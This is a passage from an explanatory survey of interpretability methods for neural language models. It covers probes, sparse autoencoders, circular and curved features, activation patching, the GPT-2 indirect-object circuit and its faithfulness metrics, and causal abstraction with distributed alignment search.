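This counts against neurons less than it seems to. Two annotators agreed that there was a pattern for 80% of the units, 82% of randomly chosen directions and 14% of random sets of sentences. The units were also coordinates of BERT's final output vector rather than hidden units of an MLP, so there was less reason to expect meaning along their axes. The experiment discredits labelling any unit, whether neuron or direction, from its top examples in one kind of text. Bolukbasi and colleagues did find some directions along which certain words became steadily more or less common in all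 four collections.

### How researchers find directions

The simplest method is a difference of means. It averages the activations on texts that have the concept, subtracts the average on texts that lack it, and scales the result to length one. However, the two groups may also differ in some other way. In the earlier two-neuron layer, suppose the French texts average 3 for "French" and 1 for "legal", while the English texts average 0 for both. The difference then points 18 degrees away from the French direction, because the French texts also have a higher average for "legal". Using pairs of texts that differ only in the concept avoids this problem, when such pairs are available.

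A linear probe also needs labelled texts. It computes a score w · x + b, and training adjusts w and b until the score predicts the label. The trained w gives the direction, and the researcher checks the probe on texts it wasn't trained on.

A probe can fail because the researcher chose the wrong concept. Lee and colleagues describe a network trained on move records from the board game Othello. Probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were right only 62–75% of the time, which looked like evidence that the network didn't store the board along directions. But probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent were right 99% of the time.

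Both methods can find only what someone has thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. For a list of m directions, often many times the number of neurons, it computes

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

The first line decides how strongly each feature is active, using learned weights eᵢ and a learned constant cᵢ. The second rebuilds the activations from the features' directions. Training adjusts all of these over billions of activations to make the following sum small:

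|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could use many directions on every input, and nothing in training would favor meaningful ones. Ideally the penalty would count the active features, but a count doesn't change when a feature's strength changes slightly, so it provides no gradient for training. Bricken and colleagues therefore used the sum of the strengths. The directions must have length one, because otherwise the autoencoder could lower the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the vectors, without making the features any sparser.

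The penalty also makes the autoencoder understate the strength of features. If a feature's true strength is 3 and λ is 0.4, the sum is smallest at a strength of 2.8. A more serious problem is that the penalty can favor adding a feature for a combination of concepts. The French legal text has strengths of 3 and 1, so describing it with two directions gives a penalty of 4λ. A single extra direction that points straight at this text needs a strength of only 3.16, which gives a penalty of 3.16λ. If French legal texts are common, the autoencoder does better with a feature for "French legal text", even if the model keeps the two concepts separate. This is one reason to doubt that an autoencoder's list of features is the only correct one.

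### Features and neurons in a one-layer model

*Towards Monosemanticity* persuaded many researchers that autoencoders work. Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders of several sizes on 8 billion activations from their one-layer model, which had 512 neurons, and focused on the one with 4,096 features.

The rater, who wasn't told which units were neurons and which were features, gave the median feature 12 out of 14 and the median neuron 0. The samples included both weak and strong activations. In another test, Claude read a description of a unit and tried to distinguish tokens the unit made more likely from random tokens. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

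One feature responded to Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. The share was 98% where the feature was strongly active and 25% where it was weakest. The neuron with the most similar activity responded to a mixture of non-English languages, so someone who studied only neurons would have missed the feature. When Bricken and colleagues removed the feature, the model became worse at predicting Arabic text. They also found a close match in a second model trained from a different random start. When they shuffled the weights in a copy of the first model, they got mostly features for single tokens.

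The scores overstate the features' advantage over neurons. One of the researchers did the rating, and there were eight times as many features as neurons, so each feature had less to cover. The features also missed part of what the layer does. Replacing the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction did 21% as much damage as removing the layer. An autoencoder with 131,072 features reduced this to 5.5%. But as the number of features grows, one feature can become several, which Bricken and colleagues call feature splitting. An autoencoder with 512 features had one for base64, a way of writing computer files as text. One with 4,096 had three, and one with 16,384 had many more, so there may be no number of features at which the list is complete.

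The method also worked on larger models. Lee and colleagues recount that in 2024 Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, and that turning the feature up made the model write about the bridge.

### Circles and curves

Some concepts don't fit on a line. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped similar directions from the autoencoders of two language models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They found that the days of the week formed a circle in calendar order in one group, and the months did the same in another.

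If the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle, neighbouring days are 51 degrees apart. Sunday and Tuesday both project 0.62 on Monday's direction, so that projection doesn't distinguish them. Another direction could give all seven days different values, but it couldn't keep every day next to its neighbours, because the week is a cycle. With two coordinates, "two days after Friday" is a turn of 103 degrees. Engels and colleagues report that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to answer such questions, and support this with interventions on the models.

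Any two directions span a plane, so a rule is needed for when a feature is really two-dimensional. "Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" requires that no choice of axes split the feature into parts that vary independently, as latitude and longitude might, or into parts that never occur together, as dog breeds might. The paper then revises the hypothesis that each feature contributes one number along one direction, so that each feature instead contributes a short list of numbers in its own small subspace.

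How far this retreats from the original view depends on what "linear" meant. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) denies that there was ever a single linear representation hypothesis. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) distinguishes the claim that each feature has one dimension from the claim that features add up and scale. A circular feature contradicts the first claim because it needs two dimensions, but its vector in that plane can still be added to the rest of the activations. The same paper shows that ordered circles can also appear when a network compresses one-dimensional features, so a circle alone doesn't show whether the underlying features have one dimension or more.

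The weekday circle may also be seven separate states that happen to lie in a ring, rather than the continuous representation of time that Engels and colleagues inferred. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) reach this conclusion in *Spokes, not a Ring*. When they moved an early-layer activation of Llama-3.1-8B around the circle in equal steps, the model's behaviour hardly changed near each day and changed quickly in between. On more than 30,000 excerpts of ordinary text that ended in a weekday, the activations clustered at the seven days and left the gaps empty. If Gupta and colleagues are right, one could describe the weekdays as seven overlapping directions, much like the pentagon, although their calendar order would still need explaining.

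*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest case of a curve. It studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text of a fixed width. The model has to track how many characters the current line already contains, although its input is only a sequence of tokens. It represents this count along a curve rather than a single direction, even though a linear probe accounted for 98.5% of the variation in the count.

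The count does not have a single direction in the sense of the original hypothesis. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages lie on a twisting curve, with six dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variation. A straight line would put neighbouring counts too close together to tell apart, and 150 perpendicular directions would use too many dimensions. The curve keeps neighbouring counts distinguishable with far fewer. A probe can still predict the count well because the count increases overall along one direction.

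The model's computation depends on the shape of the curve. The line width has its own curve, and some attention heads (the units that make up an attention layer) rotate one curve to line up with the other at an offset. The match is then strongest when the count is a certain distance short of the width, which signals that the line is nearly full. Researchers couldn't have discovered this step from the probe's direction alone. To check that the model uses the curve, Gurnee and colleagues removed the six dimensions, which made the model's predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break. They also replaced the average activation for the true count, 42, with the average for other counts, which changed whether the model started a new line.

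An autoencoder had represented the same curve as ten features, one active at roughly 35 to 55 characters, another at 45 to 65, and so on, with wider ranges for higher counts. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* describes similar features in open models and adds that their automatically written labels often missed their role in counting. Gurnee and colleagues consider the ten features and the curve two correct descriptions, but argue that breaking the curve into features imposes a "complexity tax" on anyone trying to follow the computation. However, someone had to know that the model was counting characters before they could draw the curve, while the autoencoder found the features without being given that information.

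### Tracking a concept without using it

A difference of means or a probe can show that information is present, but not that the model uses it. The same is true of an autoencoder, since it is trained only on the activations and not on what later layers do with them. Lee and colleagues point out that the literature on linear representations often fails to distinguish presence from use.

An activation can vary systematically with a quantity along a direction that has little effect on what the model predicts about that quantity. Gupta and colleagues found an example in the circle that Llama-3.1-8B's activations form for the days of the week. When a sentence named a time and a day, early hours moved the activation slightly towards the previous day and late hours moved it towards the next, by up to 6.3 degrees, where neighbouring days are at least 44 degrees apart. Engels and colleagues had taken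 a similar shift as a sign that the circle represents time within the day. Gupta and colleagues then had the model predict the hour at which a train leaves on a Wednesday, and pushed the activation along the circle towards another day. The predicted hour barely changed. It moved by one to two hours when they applied a push of the same size along the part of the difference between early-hour and late-hour activations that lies outside the circle.

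## The view that an explanation needs a causal test: ablation and activation patching

Descriptions of neurons have the same weakness as the weekday circle, because they can be accurate about something the model doesn't use. A description that predicts with 95% accuracy which passages make a neuron fire would be just as accurate if nothing later in the model used the neuron's output. People who hold the third view therefore accept a claim about a neuron or a direction only after someone has changed that neuron or direction and seen the predicted change in the model's output.

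Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe an older example from BERT. A linear probe could identify a word's part of speech from BERT's activations more than 97% of the time. But when Elazar and colleagues (2021) removed the information such probes rely on, BERT predicted words almost as well as before.

### Three rungs of evidence

To keep such claims apart, Joshi and colleagues use a ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Its rungs are association, intervention and counterfactual, and evidence from one rung does not support a claim on a higher one. For a direction that seems to stand for sentiment, the rungs look like this:

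| Rung | Question | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Does the projection predict whether a review is positive? | One can read sentiment off this layer | Whether the model uses it |
| Intervention | If we change the projection, does the model's verdict change? | Changes here affect the verdict on the prompts tested | Whether this is the only route, and whether other prompts behave alike |
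| Counterfactual | Would the model have given this review a different verdict if the projection had been lower? | A claim about this one run | Claims about other reviews |

In one example of association, a probe on layer 12 predicts the sentiment of new texts with 92% accuracy. The probe could do this even if the model tracked only something that tends to accompany sentiment, such as whether a customer wants a refund. Detection scores for neuron descriptions are also evidence of association.

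Anyone can rerun a neural network on the same review with one activation changed. Joshi and colleagues hold that this isn't enough to reach the third rung, because a counterfactual claim also needs a model of how the relevant variables depend on one another and of what stays fixed. That requirement seems too strict for a claim about a single activation, because the network itself determines what follows from the change. But it is fair for a claim such as "the model would have answered differently if it had not noticed the sarcasm", because someone has to decide which activations would then have been different, and different decisions can lead to different answers.

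In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence supported. The figure is rough because a language model did the first round of classification and treated verbs such as "encodes" as causal claims, although many researchers use them loosely.

### Patching an activation, step by step

The simplest intervention is ablation, which removes a component's contribution. Ablation is imprecise because an activation carries many pieces of information at once. While a model processes "The Colosseum is in", its activations may encode that the text is English, that it names a particular landmark, and that a location comes next. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that ablating an activation can spoil the answer if any of these mattered. Activation patching changes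 one of these pieces of information and leaves the rest unchanged.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the procedure as three runs of the model:

1. Run it on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save the activations. This is the clean run, and the answer is "Paris".
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in". This is the corrupted run, and the answer is "Rome". Nothing is wrong with the prompt, which is "corrupted" only in the sense that it no longer calls for the first answer.
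3. Run it on the Colosseum prompt again, but overwrite one activation with its value from the clean run. This might be the output of one MLP at the last token of the landmark's name. The later layers then calculate as usual.

If the third run's output moves towards "Paris", the patched activation carries information that distinguishes the two landmarks, and later layers respond to it. Researchers usually repeat this run for every layer and token position to map where the information matters. The two prompts should have the same number of tokens, so that each position in one has a counterpart in the other.

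To measure the effect, researchers use the scores, called logits, that the model gives to each possible next token. The logit difference here is the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". A patch's recovery is the share of the gap between the corrupted and the clean run that it closes:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the logit difference is +3 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and +2 in the patched run. Recovery is then (2 + 2) / (3 + 2), or 80%. Patching takes "Paris" from about one-seventh as likely as "Rome" to about seven times as likely.

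This doesn't mean that the activation holds 80% of the model's information about the Eiffel Tower, because two activations can each recover 80% if one passes the information to the other. A patch can also increase recovery by damaging the model's computation. If it merely removed the model's preference between the two cities, the logit difference would be 0 and recovery would be 2/5, or 40%. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the logits of the two answers separately.

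A patch can also change a single direction. If x is the activation in the run being altered, s is the saved activation from the other run and d is the direction, the new activation is

x′ = x + ((s − x) · d) d

This replaces the projection of x on d with that of s and leaves everything at right angles to d unchanged. If a negative review projects −2 on the sentiment direction and a positive one projects 3, patching from the positive review into the negative one adds 5d to the negative review's activation. In the two-neuron layer from earlier, the English contract has activations (−1.41, 1.41), which project 0 on the French direction and 2 on the legal direction. Patching only the French direction from the text with French 3 and legal 1 changes the activations to (0.71, 3.54), which correspond to French 3 and legal 2. Patching the whole layer would also have changed legal to 1.

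Joshi and colleagues recommend this kind of test to anyone who wants to claim from a probe's results that a model uses a concept. The test can mislead because a patch along a direction can take effect through a pathway that is normally inactive.

### Choices that change the answer

The Eiffel Tower example copies a clean activation into a corrupted run, and so tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the answer. One can also copy a corrupted activation into the clean run, which tests whether the clean activation was necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests can give opposite results. They imagine a component C that takes its input from A and B, and a researcher who patches only A:

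| Patch to A alone | C needs both A and B | C needs either A or B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean into corrupted | No effect | Restores the answer |
| Corrupted into clean | Breaks the answer | No effect |

The left-hand column resembles a chain of attention heads that depend on one another, and the right-hand column resembles a model with backup components. A patch without effect is therefore hard to interpret. Patching A can leave the output unchanged even when A carries essential information, because the model also needs the missing input from B to produce the answer. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these methods for non-experts, nevertheless takes an unchanged output to mean that the relevant information was elsewhere.

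A component can also be sufficient in a patching test without being the whole mechanism. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps: an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer detects the combination. Copying the neuron's clean activation into a run on random words is enough to restore "Prize". The head is still needed, because the neuron's clean activation was computed using the head's output. Patching corrupted activations into the clean run shows that both are necessary.

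Ablating a component requires choosing a value to replace its activation. Zero is a common choice, but it can be far from the activation's usual values. If a neuron's activation always lies between 9 and 11, later layers may depend on its being about 10. Setting it to zero would then disrupt them, even though the neuron carries almost no information about the input. Mean ablation would set it to 10 and remove only the variation. Resample ablation uses the activation from another input, which is the same operation as patching an activation from a corrupted run into a clean one. Both methods keep information that is common to all the inputs. For example, if every input should be followed by a name, neither method removes the information that a name comes next.

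In 2022, Meng and colleagues corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the vectors for a landmark's name, and concluded that models recall facts mainly in their early and middle MLP layers. When Zhang and Nanda repeated such tests on GPT-2 XL, the peak effect in those layers was two to five times higher with noise than when they swapped in another landmark's name. They suspect that noise pushes a model into states it never encountered in training, and recommend swapping whenever a suitable second prompt exists.

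Patching detects only components that respond to the difference between the two prompts, so the choice of prompts determines what one can find. Heimersheim and Nanda give three examples of prompts to pair with the Colosseum prompt. Using "The Louvre is in" traces the landmark and the recall of its location. Using "Il Colosseo è dentro" traces the language of the prompt. Changing "is in the city of" to "is in the country of" traces which fact about the landmark the model looks up. None of these swaps would reveal a component that only prepares the model to name a place.

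Results also depend on how success is measured. Logits add up across components, so a component that contributes +2 to a logit does so regardless of what the others contribute. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, the same +2 can raise the probability of the answer by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Accuracy is cruder still, since it registers a component only if that component happens to change the answer. Both guides prefer the logit difference between the two answers, which also cancels out anything that raises both logits equally.

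An ordinary patch affects everything that comes after it. If patching component A changes the output, A may act on the output directly or only through a later component B. Path patching separates the two cases by passing the changed activation to one chosen recipient while the rest of the model receives the original activation.

### The circuit for indirect objects

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) developed path patching in *Interpretability in the Wild* to explain how GPT-2 small completes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. The 2019 model is tiny by current standards, with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, but its circuit for this task is still a standard test case.

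Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7%, presumably because it also counts any other word as a mistake. The circuit therefore explains how the model selects between the two names, but not how it comes to output a name rather than some other word.

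An attention head works by giving weights to earlier tokens and copying information from those with high weights, which is called attending to them. Wang and colleagues identified 26 heads of seven kinds:

| Kind of head | Number | What it does in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Marks "went" as the word after "John" |
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", attends to the first and signals that the name is a repeat |
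| Induction | 4 | At the second "John", attends to "went" and gives a similar signal |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | 4 | At the last word, picks up this signal and turns the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | At the last word, attends to "Mary" and raises its logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lowers the logit of the name it attends to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Takes over if the name movers are missing |

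"Interpretability in the Wild" worked backwards from the output, testing how each head affected a chosen recipient, either the output itself or a set of later heads. It recorded each head's activation on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". It then gave one head its value from the second version, froze all other heads at their original values, and recorded what the recipient would receive. In a last run on the original sentence, it changed only the recipient's input and let everything after it recompute. With the output as the recipient, the logit difference fell sharply for three heads in layers 9 and 10, which the paper called name movers. With the name movers as the recipients, four heads in layers 7 and 8 stood out, and the search continued this way back to the start.

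After patching identified which heads mattered, further experiments examined what they did. On average, the name movers gave 59% of their attention to the right name. To test whether they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would add to the output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five most strongly promoted tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

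The S-inhibition heads could be passing on which name is repeated, or where it first appeared. Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from sentences in which the name, its position or both indicated the other person. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.77 when the name was reversed and to −0.99 when the position was reversed. With both reversed it was −3.16, so the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". This is better evidence than an ablation could provide, because damage alone would not produce a confident wrong answer. The results also show that the heads rely more on the name's position than on the name itself.

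The account has gaps. The experiments behind it left the MLPs in place, and the model could no longer do the task when Wang and colleagues removed all the MLPs after the first layer. The purpose of the negative name movers is also uncertain, though they may limit the penalty for confident mistakes.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging a circuit. The first, faithfulness, means that the circuit does the task as well as the full model. To test this, they replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with that head's average output over sentences containing three unrelated names. The logit difference changed by 0.46, which is 13% of the full model's 3.56, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance.

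A faithful circuit can still omit much of what the model uses. Imagine a model with two identical mechanisms, either of which is enough to produce the answer. An account of only one of them would be perfectly faithful. Completeness therefore requires the circuit and the model to stay alike when both lose the same heads. If F is the average logit difference, C the circuit, M the model and K any set of heads in the circuit, then

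|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small for every K. In the example with two mechanisms, removing the known one leaves the circuit with nothing and the model with a working spare.

There are too many sets to try them all. The gap was small for random sets and for sets made up of all the heads of one kind. But when Wang and colleagues searched for bad cases by adding one head at a time to K, they found sets with a gap of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the original logit difference, so the circuit fails this test. These sets mix several kinds of head, and the researchers found no pattern in them that they could interpret.

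Minimality requires that every head in the circuit be needed. A head passes if removing it makes a difference once some other set of heads has been removed. Every head passed, but a few changed the logit difference by only about 1% of its original value, so this is a weak requirement.

A simpler circuit shows why faithfulness is not enough. It leaves out the backup and negative name movers and some minor heads, yet its logit difference is within 0.1 of the full model's, compared with 0.46 for the larger circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that leaving out harmful heads can offset the effect of leaving out helpful ones. The simpler circuit did worse on completeness when Wang and colleagues removed random sets or whole kinds of head, though their search found equally bad cases for both circuits.

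Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to make a prediction. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating the other name as well should make it err more often. In one of their test passages, John and Mary go to a shop, an extra sentence reports that Mary enjoyed her day, and John then gives someone a bottle of milk. On such passages the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7% without the extra sentence. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, this happened 0.4% of the time, so adding a sentence was not enough to cause the errors. They concede that someone could have thought of these examples without the circuit.

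### How far the circuit depends on the method

Zhang and Nanda tried to find the heads again with ordinary patching and got different ones depending on the set-up. They detected only one of the three name movers when they changed the second "John" to "Mary", but all three with almost every variant of the method when they changed the earlier pair of names. When they measured effects by probability, they missed one of the two negative name movers. The corrupted prompt had reduced the probability of the right name to 0.03, so a negative name mover could lower it by at most that much. When the corrupted prompt used three unrelated names, the probability was 0.0005 and they missed both, though they could still find them using the logit difference.

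The score of 87% is just as sensitive. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies of this kind and found that no two had used the same ablation method. They then took the indirect-object circuit as it stood and varied the test:

| Change to the test | Effect on the faithfulness score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections between components instead of whole components | Much higher |
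| Use activations from another sentence instead of an average | Lower |
| Ignore the token positions that the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Average over more sentences with three names | Higher |
| Test only sentences that name the subject first | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each sentence and then average | Higher |

The first change matters most, because Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads. Ablating connections at the specified positions matches their hypothesis most closely, and it gave a median score well above 100%. A score above 100% means that the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the full model does, so it also fails to reproduce the model. Scores on other tasks can be much further from 100%. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024)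 reports 348% for one circuit and 7% for another.

To see the arithmetic behind the last row of the table, suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two sentences, and the circuit has 3 and 2. The totals are equal, so the first method gives 100%. Averaging the separate percentages, 75% and 200%, gives 137.5%. The circuit doesn't match the model on either sentence. Miller and colleagues found that such mismatches were common in the real data. The middle half of the scores for single sentences spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. The circuit describes the model's average behaviour much better than its behaviour on a given sentence.

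Miller and colleagues argue that no single ablation method is the correct one, using tiny transformers compiled from a known program instead of trained. In one of them, a connection carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. The connection counts as part of the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys this information, but not under resample ablation, which replaces it with an identical copy. Three automatic methods for finding circuits had seemed to make mistakes on these models, but they had used resample ablation while the answer key assumed zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues changed the key to match and had all three methods work with connections, each one found the circuit perfectly.

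The choice of ablation therefore helps determine what the experiment measures. In the indirect-object task, zero ablation tests for everything the model needs to produce "Mary", including whatever it uses to predict that a name comes next. Mean ablation keeps that information in place and tests how the model picks the right name. The 87% figure is a mean-ablation result for one set of sentences and one way of averaging.

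Most patching experiments also change one component at a time, and researchers then combine the results into a circuit. This assumes that a head's effect stays the same when another head changes. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, explain why single patches may be unable to test that assumption. Suppose head A feeds head B, B's output b normally equals A's output a, and both are 0 in the clean run. Under one account, the logit difference is b. Under another, it is b + a(b − a). The accounts agree if we patch A alone, because b still equals a, and if we patch B alone, because a stays 0. They differ only if A changes and B does not follow it, which we can arrange by patching both heads at once or by changing A and holding B at its clean value. If we change a to 1 and hold b at 0, the first account gives a logit difference of 0 and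 the second gives −1.

In real models B does not follow A so exactly, so single patches can detect such interactions, but only weakly. Kadu and colleagues examined 185 runs on GPT-2 small and two newer Qwen models. In 171 of them, patching both places at once would have made an interaction of this form more than ten times as visible, in mean square.

Kadu and colleagues then ran the missing test on the indirect-object circuit. They changed an S-inhibition head, set the name mover's output by hand, and checked whether that output still had the same effect on the logit difference. In the median run, the effect changed by only 2.62% of its typical size. When they repeated the test on 24 new prompts, the effect stayed within limits they had set in advance. They call the result exploratory because a comparison with control heads was inconclusive. The result suggests that the older measurements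 of this connection can be combined safely, but other connections would need the same test.

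## The view that an explanation must be tested as a whole

Wang and colleagues tested their indirect-object circuit mostly one kind of head at a time, then checked that the finished circuit favoured the right name about as strongly as the full model. Their account implies many more tests. If the S-inhibition heads pass on only which name is repeated and where it first appeared, their outputs on one sentence should be interchangeable with those from any other sentence that repeats the same name and first mentions it in the same position. The same reasoning applies to every other head, and one could make all the replacements at once.

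People who hold the fourth view treat an explanation as a complete hypothesis about the network's algorithm, and they want to run every test it implies. If the hypothesis is right, some changes to the network should not affect its output, and others should change it in predictable ways. The explanation is wrong to the extent that the network behaves otherwise.

### Matching an algorithm to a network

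*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) turns this idea into a procedure. The researcher writes the supposed algorithm as a causal model, which is a list of variables with a rule for calculating each one from others. For each variable, the researcher then chooses the part of the network that is supposed to carry it. Finally, the researcher replaces a variable's value with the value it takes on a different input, makes the corresponding swap in the network, and compares the outputs.

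Their example is a network that adds three digits, x, y and z. A person might add the first two and then add the third, which gives the causal model

s = x + y

output = s + z

The hypothesis is that some location L in the network, such as a group of neurons in one layer, carries the partial sum s. The test uses a base input of (1, 2, 3) and a source input of (4, 5, 6). In the causal model, s is 9 for the source input. Putting this 9 into the calculation for the base input changes the output from 6 to 9 + 3, or 12. The equivalent change in the network is to copy the activations at L from the run on (4, 5, 6) into the run on (1, 2, 3). If the hypothesis is right, the network should also output 12.

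This operation is called an interchange intervention. It is activation patching with an exact prediction of the network's output. The predicted answer can be wrong for both inputs, as 12 is here, and damage to the network would be unlikely to produce that exact answer.

One swap is still weak evidence. Each number in (4, 5, 6) is 3 higher than its counterpart in (1, 2, 3), so the output would also be 12 if L carried y + z. The source (4, 7, 9) separates the possibilities:

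| What L carries | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 7, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that later layers use | 6 | 6 |
| x | 9 | 9 |
| x + y | 12 | 14 |
| x + z | 12 | 15 |
| y + z | 12 | 17 |
| The total | 15 | 20 |

A full test would use all million ordered pairs of the 1,000 possible inputs, and the location that is supposed to carry z needs the same test. If the outputs always match, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. Even then, the activations at L might be correlated with z, and a probe might read z from them, but the swaps would have shown that later layers don't get z from L.

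Trained networks rarely pass every test, so researchers report the share that they pass:

interchange intervention accuracy = swaps where network and algorithm agree / all swaps tried

*Causal Abstraction* (2023) points out that if the source is always the same as the base, swaps change nothing and the measure reduces to ordinary accuracy. Swaps between different inputs are a much more demanding test. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a small network that gives the right answer on all four of its possible inputs. Four inputs make 16 ordered pairs, and the proposed algorithm has two variables to swap, so there are 32 tests. The network fails six of them, for an interchange intervention accuracy of 81.25%, so it doesn't follow the proposed algorithm in the proposed places.

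In 2021 Geiger and colleagues applied the method to a version of BERT trained to classify pairs of sentences by whether one follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences contained many words such as "every", "no" and "not", and BERT classified 88% of the pairs correctly, against 46% for an older kind of network. They tested the hypothesis that BERT computes how matching phrases relate, for example "some happy baker" and "no baker", and builds its answer from these relations. For almost every phrase, they found a sizeable set of examples within which all the swaps worked. The sets were much smaller for the older network. Probes found the relation between the two object phrases at nearly every location, but the swaps worked at only a few, so the method distinguished information that BERT used from information that was merely present.

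This is still a partial success. The match held on subsets of the examples, and the researchers tested each relation within its own simplified algorithm, so they did not show that BERT follows the whole scheme at once.

### Learning where a variable is

A failed test can mean that the algorithm is wrong or that the researcher looked in the wrong place. The early studies looked only at groups of neurons, and Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, use a very small network to show what this can miss. The network takes two inputs, p and q, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. It has two hidden units:

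h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8, which happens only when p and q are both 1 and the sum is 1.88. An obvious hypothesis is that h₁ carries p and h₂ carries q. We can test this by taking (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, then replacing the base's p with the source's. The algorithm then has two 1s and outputs "true". In the network, h₁ takes its source value of 0.60 while h₂ keeps its base value of 0.94. The sum is 1.54, so the network outputs "false" and the hypothesis fails.

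But the hidden units are only p and q turned by 20 degrees. If one turns the activations back, swaps the first coordinate and turns them forward again, the sum is 1.88 and the network answers "true". The algorithm was right all along, and p simply lay along a direction that isn't a neuron axis. (The network has no nonlinear function at its hidden units, so nothing favours those axes.)

Distributed alignment search finds such directions by training a rotation matrix. It multiplies the base and source activations by this matrix, replaces the coordinates assigned to a variable with their values from the source, rotates the result back, and runs the rest of the network. Training adjusts only the rotation, not the network's weights, so that the network's outputs after such swaps match the algorithm's as often as possible. When a variable is assigned a single coordinate, the swap patches one direction,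 which comes from the search rather than from a probe or a difference of means.

Geiger and colleagues reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100% on two tasks. In one, a small network saw two pairs of items and had to say whether the pairs were alike, with matching items in both or in neither. The network had one variable for each pair. In the other, a language model had to judge whether replacing one word with another preserved a sentence's truth, as replacing "dog" with "mammal" can. The accuracy was 100% for a variable that recorded whether the first word implied the second.

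Further analysis showed that the language model's "variable" was two representations side by side, one for each word. Copying both words has the same effect on the answer as copying the relation between them, so researchers could not distinguish the two from the swaps alone. In the equality network, however, the variables did not split into representations of the separate items. Even after a perfect score, a researcher therefore needs to test finer hypotheses to determine exactly what a location contains.

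### Four algorithms for Alpaca

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, extended the search so that it also learns how many coordinates each variable needs. They applied it to Alpaca, a model with 7 billion weights that is now long out of date. The prompt gave Alpaca a price and two bounds and told it to say yes only if the price lay between them. It was right about 85% of the time. The researchers proposed four algorithms, each of which would solve the task perfectly, and looked for the variables of each:

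| Algorithm | Variables to find | Accuracy of swaps, random rotation | Best accuracy of swaps, learned rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the lower bound | Is the price above the lower bound? | about 0.50 | 0.85 or more |
| Check both bounds | Is it above the lower bound? Is it below the upper bound? | about 0.50 | 0.85 or more |
| Measure the distance from the middle | The midpoint between the bounds | about 0.60 | about 0.72 |
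| Compare with a stored range | The pair of bounds | about 0.60 | about 0.72 |

These algorithms give the same answers, so accuracy can't distinguish them, but swapping intermediate values between inputs can. Suppose the base input is $9.50 with bounds of $1.30 and $8.55, and the source input is $3.50 with bounds of $2.00 and $6.00. If one swaps in the source's answer to "is it below the upper bound?", the base's output should change from no to yes. If one swaps in the source's pair of bounds instead, the output should stay no, because $9.50 is outside that range too.

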